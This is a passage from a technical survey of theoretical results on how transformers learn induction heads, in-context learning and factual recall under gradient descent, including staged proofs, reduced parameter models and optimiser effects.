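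The calculation drops many small terms and, in the last step, replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation. The error bound is small only if the vocabulary has far more than T² tokens, where T is the prompt length. The experiment uses a vocabulary of 65 characters and prompts of 256 positions, which is well outside this range, so the theorem does not strictly cover the results it is used to explain. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, call the argument heuristic. They prove a theorem that follows training to the end and bounds the final loss.

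### How the gradient finds the token that matters

In their task, a graph gives each position at most one "parent", an earlier position, not necessarily the previous one, on which its token depends. The graph is the same in all sequences, but each sequence has its own random table of transition probabilities. If the parent is always the previous position, the sequence is a Markov chain and the model needs an induction head. Another graph makes each odd position the parent of the even position after it, as in a prompt that lists the inputs and outputs of an unknown function.

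The solution has the same two layers for every such graph. The first layer copies each position's parent token into that position. The second attends from the last token, say A, to all positions whose parent was A and averages the tokens at those positions. If B followed A three times and C followed it once, the model predicts B with probability 0.75.

Nichani and colleagues use a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information never overlap. When they trained all the weights, only three blocks grew large. For the proof, they fix the weights outside these blocks at zero and the output block at its final value. Training then changes only the first layer's attention scores between positions and the second layer's scores between tokens. The first layer's scores start at zero, and the second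 layer's start as a small multiple of the identity matrix, which means each token already weakly matches copies of itself.

Gradient descent trains the first layer before the second. For each position i, it increases attention most to the earlier position j with the highest value of

g(i, j) = E[π(sᵢ|sⱼ) / μ(sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the token at position i, π(sᵢ|sⱼ) is the probability of moving from sⱼ to sᵢ in that sequence's table, and μ(sᵢ) is the overall frequency of sᵢ in the sequence. The ratio is above 1 if sᵢ is more likely after sⱼ than it is overall. When j is the parent of i, g(i, j) equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, which measures how strongly they depend on each other and is zero if they are independent.

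Suppose the alphabet has two letters. In half of the sequences, each letter repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half it switches with probability 0.9. Both letters have a frequency of 0.5. For the previous position, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the tenth. The average is 1.64, so g is 0.64. For the position two places back, g is zero because a gain of 0.51 in the repeating sequences cancels an equal loss in the switching ones. For the position three places back, g is 0.41. Attention to the previous position therefore grows fastest.

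Attention always comes to favor the parent because of the data processing inequality, the theorem that information cannot increase as it passes along a chain. Any other earlier token can be related to sᵢ only through the parent, so it cannot reveal more about sᵢ than the parent does. The parent's lead also reinforces itself, and by the end of this stage nearly all of the attention is on the parent. Positions without a parent get almost no gradient and continue to attend uniformly.

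In the second stage, the second layer's scores grow until the match between A and A′ is sharp. For Markov chains, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss then shrinks as a power of the sequence length, up to a logarithmic factor. The trained model also works on transition tables unlike those in the training data, as long as no transition is too rare. The theorem requires sequences that are long compared with the vocabulary size, whereas the three-step argument requires sequences that are short compared with it.

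Bietti and colleagues found that the second layer learns first, but in the model of Nichani and colleagues the first layer does. The starting weights explain the difference. Nichani and colleagues start training with a correct output block and a second layer that weakly matches A with A′. The first layer's gradient is proportional to this initial match, so without it the gradient would be zero. In both cases, a layer can learn only once the later layers make some use of its output.

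### Matching several earlier tokens

A word often depends on more than one earlier word, called its parents. For such data, Nichani and colleagues built a transformer with one head per parent and saw that training found the same solution, but they could not prove that it would. The heads start out alike, and each has to learn to attend to a different parent. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) prove a result for n-gram chains, in which each token depends on n earlier ones.

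The model has two attention layers, with a normalised feed-forward layer between them in place of an MLP. Each head in the first attention layer copies the token at one fixed distance, such as one or two places back. The feed-forward layer selects which of these copies to compare. The second attention layer looks for earlier positions where the selected copies match those at the current position, and averages the tokens at those earlier positions. If the model has selected the two previous tokens and the prompt ends in A B, it looks for earlier occurrences of A B and predicts what followed them.

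The selection works through one adjustable strength for each subset of the heads, up to a maximum size. With three heads and a maximum of two, there are seven subsets, including the empty one. Chen and colleagues prove that the subset S that grows fastest is the one with the highest modified chi-squared mutual information:

Ĩ(S) = E[(Σₖ μ(k|Z)² / μ(k) − 1) · μ(Z)]

Here Z is the tokens at the distances in S, μ(k|Z) is the probability that token k comes next given those tokens, and μ(Z) is the frequency of that combination. The part in brackets measures how informative the combination is about the next token. The factor μ(Z) penalises large subsets, because long combinations are rare and the prompt contains few earlier matches to average over.

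If all combinations are equally common, each token added to the subset divides the score by the size of the vocabulary. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the information value is 0.5 for the previous token alone and 1.2 for the previous two together. The scores are 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 and 1.2/9 ≈ 0.13, so the model compares only the previous token, even though the next token depends on both. The model is guaranteed to find the exact parents if each token has only one parent, or if the model considers only subsets of the right size.

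Training has three stages, which train the feed-forward layer, the first layer's heads and the second attention layer in turn. The selected subset comes to dominate exponentially fast, the heads sharpen at a polynomial rate, and the second layer's attention eventually grows only logarithmically. Because these speeds differ so much, Chen and colleagues expect the same order to appear when all the weights are trained together. But when they tried this on chains with parents one and two places back, the model at first favoured the tokens two and three places back. The correct pair took over later, with a sharp drop in the loss, and its final share was about 0.6 instead of the predicted 1.

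The theorem also assumes that each head already favours its own distance, so which head copies which token is decided before training. For three heads and a window of three tokens, the condition requires each head to place at least 98.8 percent of its attention on its assigned token before training begins. In the staged experiment the figure was about 91 percent. The theorem therefore explains how the model selects the tokens to compare, but it explains little about how the copying heads form. The proof for a single parent does explain this, since its first layer starts with uniform attention.

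### When the data allow a shortcut

A model can fit some training data with an easier solution than an induction head. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study prompts that consist of ℓ irrelevant tokens, a trigger, its successor, ℓ more irrelevant tokens and the trigger again. If ℓ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the right answer is at position 5. The model can copy the token after the earlier trigger, as an induction head does, or it can copy the token in the middle of the prompt. Both methods give the right answer on every training prompt. In the test prompts, the two runs of irrelevant tokens have different lengths, so only the induction head works.

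Their model has a single layer. Each position's embedding already includes the previous token, so the model does not have to learn to copy it. The theorem covers one large gradient step on the value matrix and one on the attention matrix, starting from zero. The step on the attention matrix creates two kinds of links. Positional links connect position 9 to position 5 for ℓ = 3, position 11 to position 6 for ℓ = 4, and so on. Trigger links connect a trigger to the positions right after that same trigger, as in an induction head.

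Each gap length strengthens only its own positional link, while all of them strengthen the same trigger links. Varied gaps therefore weaken the shortcut relative to the induction head. If q(ℓ) is the share of training prompts with gap ℓ, the strength that this gap contributes is roughly proportional to q(ℓ)/ℓ, because uniform attention gives each position less weight in a longer prompt. The ratio of the strongest positional link to the total is

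R = max q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ Σ q(ℓ)/ℓ

With m different triggers, the total is split among m trigger links, so the critical value of R is of order 1/m. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model answers every test prompt correctly if R is below one constant times 1/m, and fails on some if R is above another constant times 1/m.

R is 1 when all gaps have the same length. It falls to 0.27 when they are spread evenly from 3 to 8 and to 0.20 when they are spread evenly from 10 to 15, so longer gaps help even when their range is no wider. To get R down to 1/m, where m is the number of triggers, the range has to grow exponentially with m if the gaps start at 1. A range proportional to m is enough if they start at a length proportional to m.

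However, longer prompts take more computation to process. Assuming that computation grows with the square of the gap length, Kawata and colleagues calculate which distribution requires the least computation while keeping R at 1/m. It uses gaps from 1 to m, each with a share proportional to its length. For three triggers, the shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

They also prove a version for finite training sets. For fixed gaps and triggers, the number of prompts it requires grows roughly as the fifth power of the vocabulary size, which is probably far more than training needs. With 16 tokens, the fifth power is about a million, but 8,192 prompts were enough in their experiments to show the change from shortcut to induction head.

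In these experiments the gaps ranged from 3 to 15 tokens. Accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise as the longest training gap increased, and high accuracy was harder to reach with more triggers. Models trained on a narrow range of gaps often copied the token in the middle of the prompt, as the theory predicts. Kawata and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer with MLPs, updating all its weights together with the standard optimiser AdamW. Wider ranges again improved accuracy on unequal gaps, though the transition was more gradual. Ordinary text rarely has such regular gaps, so the shortcut is probably a greater danger in artificial training data that follow a fixed template.

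### What the proofs assume

All four results simplify training in similar ways.

| Theorem | What trains, in order | Loss | Embeddings | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Second-layer output, second-layer attention, first-layer attention (one step each) | Population | Frozen, random | Zero |
| Nichani and colleagues | First-layer attention, second-layer attention | Population | Fixed, orthogonal | First layer zero, second layer a weak match of each token with its copy |
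| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward layer, first-layer attention, second-layer attention | Population | Fixed, orthogonal | Each head already favours one distance, second-layer attention nearly uniform |
| Kawata and colleagues | Value matrix, attention matrix (one step each, single layer) | Population, and a finite-sample version | Fixed, orthogonal, with the previous token included | Zero |

These proofs identify a signal in the training data that gradient descent can use. Depending on the proof, the signal is a surplus of the right answer, the information in a parent token, or a link that prompts of all lengths share. The proofs can also predict how a change in the data will affect the result, as with the positional shortcut. But they do not prove that ordinary training, which changes all the weights at once, takes the same path.

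Staged training is the assumption that most limits what we can conclude. In ordinary training, each matrix learns while the others are still changing, which can help or hinder it. Bietti and colleagues found that the two attention matrices seemed to benefit from learning together. They also found that the second layer's output matrix and the bigram layer competed late in training, and both drifted away from the predicted form. A staged proof also leaves out the early preference for the wrong tokens in Chen and colleagues' joint run. Because the theorist chooses how long each stage lasts, these theorems cannot predict how long a plateau lasts when all layers learn together.

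Which circuit forms can also depend on the starting weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows this in a simplified three-layer transformer, where three different induction circuits can solve the same task. A proof that assumes one convenient set of starting weights therefore does not establish which circuit training would produce from another.

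Fixed orthogonal embeddings avoid the noise from overlaps, but they leave out how a model learns its embeddings. Analyses of more realistic architectures still need simplifications like this. The construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses an MLP and layer normalisation, which rescales each position's vector. However, its gradient descent proof covers training only for the positional encodings and the attention layer, and treats the other parts as approximately optimal, because the full analysis is intractable even for simple Markov chains.

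The data are also simpler than text. *Selective induction Heads* criticises work on Markov chains for using a single fixed pattern of dependence, because in real language the relevant earlier word changes from sentence to sentence. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* instead draws a new pattern for each prompt. It proves that a two-layer transformer can solve this task by weighing the possible patterns according to the evidence in the prompt, and finds in experiments that trained transformers come close to this method. The theorem proves only that such a transformer exists, so it does not extend the results on gradient descent to changing patterns.

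The best evidence that the simplified proofs describe real training is from experiments that drop some of the proofs' assumptions. When Nichani and colleagues trained every weight of their two-layer model, the first layer's attention came to match the parent graph, as in the proof, for a variety of graphs. But the models were small and the data artificial, in one case with ten distinct tokens and sequences of length 20.

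## Models that reduce training to a few equations

Staged proofs don't show what happens when all the layers learn at once. Other theorists study this case by simplifying the model until a few numbers describe it, so that they can track them all together. Some of these simplified models are educated guesses about what matters in a larger network, while others are proved to follow from symmetries in the training data.

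### A plateau from nested softmaxes

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) proposed a three-parameter model of the induction head. The prompts list N items, each followed by its label, and end with an item whose label the network must give. If the items are new, the network can only get the label from the prompt.

Reddy first trained an ordinary two-layer attention network with an MLP classifier on top. Its accuracy on new items rose slowly, then jumped to nearly perfect. In the slow phase, the network learned to name one of the labels in the prompt at random. With 8 pairs and 32 possible labels, this raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The two attention patterns of an induction head appeared together at the jump.

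The small model replaces the two attention layers with three numbers. The first, written here as α, sets how strongly each token attends to the previous one. The second, β, sets how strongly the last item attends to a position that holds a copy of the same item. The third is a general preference for labels over items. The model reproduced the jump, even when Reddy fixed the third number at zero.

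The jump comes from nesting one softmax inside another. The first layer's softmax determines how much of the item reaches its label's position. The second layer multiplies this amount by β and applies another softmax. Suppose there are 8 pairs, the question is about the last one, and the second layer gives every position except the correct label's a score of zero.

| α | β | Share of the item in its label's copy | Attention to the correct label |
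|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The loss stays flat at first because raising only one of the two numbers barely reduces it. But a larger α increases the gradient for β, and vice versa, so once both start to grow, they speed each other up and the loss drops sharply. The classifier adds a third softmax around these two, since finding the correct label helps only if the classifier turns it into a prediction. Reddy attributes the jump to the network learning these three nested scores one after another.

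Reddy chose the parameters to match the patterns in the trained network. These few parameters are enough to produce a sudden jump, but the model does not prove that gradient descent on full weight matrices reduces to them.

### From thousands of weights to nineteen

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for a similar task. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of D numbers. The network has two attention layers, which append their outputs to the residual stream, and a linear output layer. Its three weight matrices contain 4D², 16D² and 8D² weights, for a total of 28D², or 28,672 when D = 32.

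The proof uses the fact that the data have no preferred direction. Rotating all the item and label vectors in the same way gives prompts that are just as likely as the originals, so the gradient averaged over all prompts cannot change either. For a block G of the gradient that compares one token's content with another's, this means that

E G Eᵀ = G

for every rotation or reflection E. If E flips the sign of the second coordinate, it also flips the sign of the entry in row 1, column 2 of G, so this entry must be zero. The same argument removes every other entry off the diagonal. If E swaps two coordinates, it swaps two diagonal entries, so these must be equal. The whole block is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, and a single number describes it.

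Each block that compares positions has two numbers, one for matching a position vector with itself and one for matching an item's position with its label's. Blocks that would mix content with position are zero. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. A network whose weights all start at zero has this form, and it keeps the form throughout training because weights of this form have gradients of the same form. These 19 numbers therefore describe the network completely.

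Muşat and colleagues trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of prompts at each step. The weights took the predicted form, and only three of the 19 numbers grew large. These three form an induction head in which α and β play the same roles as in Reddy's model and γ sends the retrieved label to the output. Training only these three gave almost the same loss curve, but the loss dropped slightly earlier.

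### Why the wait grows with the square of the prompt

With only three numbers left, the loss has an explicit formula. Muşat and colleagues assume that all input vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and that the question always concerns the last pair. The squared error is then

L = 1 − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)²

where s = exp(β e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)). The fraction inside the exponential is the first layer's softmax, so this loss has the same nesting as Reddy's model.

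They prove that under gradient flow from zero, γ reaches 1/2 first, after a time of order N, followed by β and then α, both after times of order N². All three numbers train together, so this order comes from the training dynamics. It matches the order in which Bietti and colleagues trained the corresponding matrices one by one.

As in Bietti and colleagues' calculation, both layers at first attend equally to every position. The rates follow from how weak this makes each signal:

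- For γ, the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of what the second layer retrieves from the 2N items and labels. The output weight can use this small share immediately. While α and β are near zero, γ grows at the rate (1 − γ)/N and reaches 1/2 after about 0.7N.
- For β, the correct label's position contains only about 1/(2N) of the item it should match. The second layer's softmax contributes another factor of 1/(2N). Together they give β a rate of about 1/(2N²) once γ is close to 1.
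- For α, the rate is about β times the rate of β. It is zero at the start, and α overtakes β in speed only when β passes 1.

An approximate solution of the equations gives these times, in units of gradient-flow time:

| Event | 100 pairs | 800 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| γ reaches 1/2 | 70 | 550 |
| β reaches 1/2 | 9,700 | 620,000 |
| α reaches 1/2 | 17,000 | 1.1 million |
| The loss drops | 25,000 | 1.6 million |

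With eight times as many pairs, the wait is therefore about 64 times as long. With 100 pairs, learning γ lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.995. The loss then barely changes until about time 25,000, when it falls almost to zero within about 100 time units.

Muşat and colleagues count the induction head as present once all three numbers exceed 1/2, but this happens well before the drop. With 100 pairs, the correct label then gets only about 0.5 percent of the attention, barely more than if attention were spread equally. The drop also takes time of order N², so the time scales the same way by either measure. In experiments that trained only these three numbers, the measured times followed the quadratic law, although the thresholds for α and β were 0.1 instead of 0.5.

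### Memorised associations slow the induction head

Three of the same researchers extended the symmetry argument to a wider class of tasks in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Each prompt is a list of short blocks of tokens at random distances from one another. The class includes simple copying, matching several earlier tokens, and k-hop lookups. It also allows fixed associations between tokens that a model can memorise, such as "Alan" usually preceding "Turing".

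The symmetry here is a relabelling of the vocabulary that keeps associated tokens paired. This symmetry limits an attention head to a few elementary actions. The head can match a token with itself or its usual partner, and a position with itself or one a fixed number of places back. It can apply these actions to the original vectors or to copies made by earlier heads. Weights built from these actions form an "invariant manifold", a region that gradient descent never leaves if it starts there.

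For two layers with one head each, the manifold has 28 dimensions, four of which grew appreciably in training. Three were the α, β and γ of the induction head. The fourth, δ, maps the current token directly to its memorised partner. With only α, β and γ kept, one trained model was 75 percent accurate on questions that required the prompt, compared with 77 percent for the full model. Also removing any one of these three reduced accuracy to 5 percent or less. With only δ kept, the model was 99 percent accurate on questions that required memory.

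The two mechanisms compete because the same prompt can often be answered in both ways. Let f_r be the share of questions about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise. Let f_v be the share of questions about common tokens whose answer in this prompt differs from the usual one, as when "Alan" precedes "Baker". Once the model has memorised the associations, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to

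f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

times its original size. If both shares are 0.1, memory already answers 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the questions. These have almost no error left, so they contribute almost no gradient. The factor is the remaining 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With a gradient about a fifth as strong, the induction head would take roughly five times as long to form if nothing else changed.

The formula is exact only when the associations are fully memorised and the vocabulary is very large. The proof also assumes that a common token's usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the prompt by chance. Without this assumption, the formula has an extra error on the order of the number of blocks times the share of common tokens, divided by the number of different common tokens. With 4 blocks, 16 different common tokens and a share of 0.9, this error is about 0.2, as large as the factor itself.

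Repetition within a prompt has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times among many other pairs, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large, because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction while the effects of the unrelated pairs cancel out on average. Three copies would raise the factor of 0.19 to about 0.57.

These two theorems help explain earlier experiments. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that in-context learning required data with many classes and items that occur in bursts. Reddy found the same dependence in the small network, and the model with only α, β and a classifier reproduced it. Having many classes slows memorisation, and bursts help the induction head form faster. When class frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common class has a frequency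 proportional to 1/k, both memorisation and in-context learning developed. The common classes appeared often enough to be memorised, while the many rare ones still favoured the induction head.

In Reddy's account, whichever of the two mechanisms reduces the loss first removes the training signal that would strengthen the other. The theorem about f_r and f_v covers only the case in which memory comes first, and it does not explain why in-context learning sometimes fades later in training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this fading with another reduced model, in which a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the prompt and one that uses the weights. The paper derives conditions under which in-context learning appears and later disappears, and a full transformer trained on the same simplified data behaved similarly.

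### Three circuits compete in three layers

A model with three layers of one head each can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. *Invariant Learning Dynamics* uses several thousand training runs to test what determines which pair forms the induction head. The runs varied the starting strength of two weights. One lets layer 2 use the copy made by layer 1, and the other lets layer 3 use the copy made by layer 2. All other weights started at zero.

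The size of a circuit's own starting weights only partly predicted whether it won. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when the initial match between those layers was strong. But a stronger match between layers 1 and 2 also helped the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which does not use that match, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both matches to be strong.

The likely reason is that some circuits share parts. The two circuits that include layer 1 both use it to copy the previous token, so at first strengthening one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses layer 2 to copy the previous token and competes with both. If this circuit starts strong, it can hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, which makes it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to develop. The boundaries between competing circuits were sharp, so a small change in the starting weights could change the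 outcome.

### From 4-grams to the induction head

*How Transformers Get Rich* studies a different kind of competition, in which the model has to learn a simple rule and an induction head at the same time. The simple rule is to output the token two places before the last one, which makes it a 4-gram rule because the prediction depends only on the three most recent tokens. The tokens are random numbers, and the model has six trainable parameters. The first layer is trained first, learns to copy the previous token, and is then frozen. In the second layer, the query and key weights stay equal, so four numbers describe the rest of training.

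The 4-gram rule is learned almost at once. By the time its loss has fallen by 99 percent, the loss of the induction head has fallen by at most 1 percent. The induction head then stays on a plateau whose length is proportional to

(1 + r)² L ln(1/σ) / w²

Here L is the prompt length, r is the weight of the 4-gram rule relative to the induction head in the target, σ is the small starting value of all parameters, and w measures how strongly the target head favours matching tokens. After the plateau, the induction head appears suddenly.

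The delay has two causes. The first is that the attention score contains the product of the query and key weights, so the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Two small equal weights therefore grow exponentially, and for a long time they seem hardly to change. To get from 0.01 to 0.5 they must grow fiftyfold, and halfway through that time they have only reached 0.07. The 4-gram rule, by contrast, depends on a positional weight that grows at a steady rate from the start. The second cause is that the induction head accounts for a much smaller part of the initial loss than the 4-gram rule does, especially in long prompts. Raising r from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long.

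This plateau grows in proportion to the prompt length, whereas the wait in Muşat and colleagues' model grows with the square of the prompt length. Analyzing training in stages can account for the difference. If the first layer already copies perfectly, the rate for β loses one of its two factors of 1/(2N), and Muşat and colleagues' equations also give a time of order N. A staged analysis can therefore make the wait look much shorter than it is when both layers learn together.

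### How far the reductions hold

The strongest results in this group depend on where training starts. *Invariant Learning Dynamics* proves that the manifold is invariant, meaning that a model that starts on it stays on it during training, but not that a model starting elsewhere moves towards it. Ordinary random weights start outside the manifold, and the evidence that they move closer comes from experiments, including some on two five-layer transformers trained on two-hop lookups. Discarding everything outside the manifold's 1,428 dimensions left one model's accuracy at 91 percent and changed the other's from 94 to 95 percent.

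Even there, the models used more than the smallest textbook circuit. One model needed only seven of the 1,428 dimensions to reach 92 percent accuracy, and the other needed only five to reach 84 percent. With just the four dimensions that make up the expected two-hop circuit, their accuracy fell to 59 and 72 percent, respectively. The extra dimensions seem to reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. Guo and colleagues' three-parameter model of two-hop reasoning, described later, needs a similar check against full transformers.

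The quadratic law also leaves out part of the delay in real transformers, which have separate query and key matrices. Muşat and colleagues merge these into one matrix, which they can start at zero because its gradient there is not zero. Separate matrices that both start at zero would never change, which is why *How Transformers Get Rich* needs a small positive σ and why σ affects the length of the plateau.

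Assuming orthogonal inputs requires at least 2N dimensions for N pairs. This requirement is easy to meet for short lists but not for prompts with many thousands of different tokens. The larger symmetry proof also keeps the value and output matrices fixed, and only sketches an extension to trainable ones.

Gradient-flow time differs from the number of training steps. With plain gradient descent, a small step of size η advances time by η, so a wait of 25,000 units takes about 250,000 steps at η = 0.1. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a gradient of order 1/N² may still produce a step of ordinary size, and the wait need not grow as N². Muşat and colleagues tested the quadratic law with plain gradient descent. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam, only to train a model on eight pairs for 300 steps and inspect its weights.

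## Proofs about how facts are learned

One transformer layer can store about as many facts as it has parameters, according to the capacity theorems above. Theorists have separately studied how training stores those facts, in what order and from how many examples, using simplified equations of training like those for the induction head.

### A stage that ignores the subject

Nichani and colleagues analyse gradient flow on their factual recall task, in which each prompt contains one subject, one relation and otherwise only noise tokens. For this analysis they use a single attention layer with orthogonal embeddings, no softmax in the attention and no MLP. They merge the query matrix with the key matrix, and the value matrix with the output matrix. The score of answer a is then the sum of w(z)·v(a, z) over the tokens z in the prompt, where w(z) is the attention weight from the last position to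 token z and v(a, z) is how strongly token z supports answer a.

The first theorem states that the population loss goes to zero. The proof relies on gradient flow keeping the difference between w(z)² and the sum of v(a, z)² over all answers a constant for every token z. This difference is positive at the start, so w(z) can never reach zero, and the model never stops attending to the subject or the relation. As long as a wrong answer has a noticeable probability, the gradient on some weight still pushes that probability down.

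The second theorem describes how training reaches zero loss when there are many more subjects than relations. The weights for relations grow first, while those for subjects and noise tokens stay close to zero, so at some point the model predicts from the relation alone. If asked for the capital of France, it names the capital of a random country. Nichani and colleagues call this a hallucination stage because the answer is plausible but unrelated to the subject.

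One experiment used 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, or 32 answers in all. An untrained model gives each answer a probability of 1/32, for a loss of log 32, or 3.47. The loss fell to log 8, or 2.08, stayed there for a while and then went to zero. At log 8, the model spreads its probability over the eight answers that fit the relation. A single attention head with a softmax and random embeddings went through a similar stage.

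The theorem requires at least 8R√(2D) subjects, where R is the number of relations and D is the number of answers per relation. In this example that is 128 subjects, eight times as many as the experiment used. The intermediate stage can therefore appear with far fewer subjects than the proof requires, though it may look different if there are too few.

### Why relations come first

The order follows from the equations for the two kinds of weights. For a subject or relation z, gradient flow gives

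dv(a, z)/dt = p(z) · w(z) · [p(a|z) − p̂(a|z)]

dw(z)/dt = p(z) · Σₐ v(a, z) · [p(a|z) − p̂(a|z)]

Here p(z) is the share of prompts that contain z, p(a|z) is the share of those prompts whose answer is a, and p̂(a|z) is the average probability the model gives to a across those prompts. Each weight appears in the growth rate of the other, so small weights grow exponentially, at a rate equal to p(z) times the length of the error vector, whose entries are the differences in brackets.

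In the example, each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in a sixteenth. At the start, p̂ is 1/32 for every answer. If the eight answers to a relation are equally common, each is right in 1/8 of the prompts with that relation, and the error vector has length √(8·(3/32)² + 24·(1/32)²), or about 0.31. A subject has four answers, one per relation, each right a quarter of the time, and its error vector has length of about 0.47. A subject therefore narrows down the answer more than a relation does, but it appears only a quarter as often. The growth rates are 0.25 × 0.31 ≈ 0.077 for relations and 0.0625 × 0.47 ≈ 0.029 for subjects. Because the growth is exponential, the subject weights grow only about sixfold in the time it takes the relation weights to grow a hundredfold.

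The same equations explain the plateau. Once the model predicts correctly from the relation, the relation's error is zero and its weights stop growing. The subject's error is unchanged from the start, because the predictions for the four relations average to 1/32 per answer. The subject weights keep growing slowly, and the loss hardly changes until they are large enough to affect the prediction.

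### An optimiser that evens out the pace

This order depends on the optimiser as well as the data. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies the same model trained with Muon, an optimiser widely used for large language models. Any gradient matrix is a sum of outer products of perpendicular vectors, and each product has a strength, called a singular value. Muon sets all these strengths to 1 before each update, so weak directions in the gradient move the weights as far as strong ones.

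Li and colleagues assume that every pair of subject and relation has its own answer. They also assume that the subject and relation weights start at equal sizes, in a symmetric form that training preserves. The probability of the right answer then splits into two factors,

1/(1 + (S − 1)e^(−m_S)) × 1/(1 + (R − 1)e^(−m_R))

where S is the number of subjects, m_S is the extra score for answers about the right subject, and m_R is the extra score for answers that fit the right relation. With both at zero, the probability is 1/(SR), which is a random guess. If only m_R has grown large, it is 1/S, as in the hallucination stage.

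With S subjects and R relations, the relation part of the gradient of the merged value and output matrix starts out √(S/R) times as strong as the subject part. Gradient flow therefore takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subjects as the relations, up to logarithmic factors. Muon removes the difference in strength, and Li and colleagues prove that it learns both in about the same time, again up to logarithmic factors. In their simulation with 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subjects took about twice as long to learn as the relations under gradient flow, as predicted, and close to the same time under the idealised form of Muon.

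Muon also speeds up the end of training. As the probability of the right answer approaches 1, the gradient shrinks, so gradient flow needs time roughly proportional to 1/δ to reduce the error to δ. For Muon, the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing the error from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes gradient flow several times as long as reaching 1 percent did. By the theorem's formula, with 64 subjects, the same reduction adds only about an eighth to the time Muon took to reach 1 percent.

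Li and colleagues tested this by training a 35-million-parameter Pythia model on questions about 8,192 invented people with six attributes each. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the rate at which the model gave another person's answer hardly fell before step 10,000. It fell much earlier with Muon, and AdamW was in between. After about 30,000 steps, all three optimizers reached similar accuracy, so Muon sped up learning without increasing the number of facts the model finally knew.

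The theory makes no single prediction for Adam. In its idealised form, Adam moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. These signs depend on the coordinates in which the embeddings are written. Li and colleagues tried different orthogonal embeddings and found that some led the model to learn subjects and relations at the same pace, some led it to learn relations much faster, and some led it to learn subjects faster.

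Learning everything at the same pace doesn't always help. Li and colleagues cite related work in which Muon made simple networks worse at finding structure shared across tasks, or more likely to rely on misleading features. But factual recall needs both the subject and the relation, so learning the slower one sooner can only help.

### Finite data and overlapping embeddings

These theorems assume unlimited data and embeddings that never overlap. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions for a simpler recall task. Each prompt consists of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V. One token, at a random position, is informative. Each possible informative token has its own label, and there is no separate relation. A special trigger vector marks the informative position, as if an earlier layer had flagged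 it. The model has to learn to attend to the trigger and learn all V labels from N prompts, with random embeddings of dimension d.

Training consists of three gradient steps, starting from zero:

1. A small step on the value matrix. Attention is still uniform, so the informative token makes up only 1/L of what the model reads. The step creates a weak link from each token to its label, along with a lot of noise from the other tokens.
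2. A large step on the merged key and query matrix. Attending to the informative token now slightly improves the prediction, so this step strengthens attention to the trigger.
3. A large step on the value matrix. If attention has found the right position, the model now reads almost only informative tokens, and learning their labels is easy.

Success therefore depends on the second step. Each token is informative in 1/V of the prompts, and uniform attention weakens the signal by 1/L in the first step and again in the second. The signal for the trigger is therefore of order 1/(VL²). Vural and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the vocabulary grows if this signal exceeds three sources of error, up to logarithmic factors:

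| Term | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1/(VL²) | The trigger marks the informative token |
| Gradient noise | 1/(N √L d min(d, L)) | The number of prompts is finite |
| Mean bias | 1/(N √(Vd) min(d, L)) | The token vectors do not average to zero |
| MLP noise | 1/(N d √m) | The MLP's first layer has fixed random weights |

The last term applies only if the model has an MLP, whose width is m. It is the largest of the three errors when m is well below both d²L and dV. The condition then becomes

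N · d · √m ≳ V · L²

where ≳ ignores constants and logarithms. If L doubles, the right side becomes V · (2L)² = 4VL², so N · d · √m has to quadruple. Four times as many prompts would be enough, as would four times the embedding dimension. The width alone would have to grow sixteenfold, because only its square root counts.

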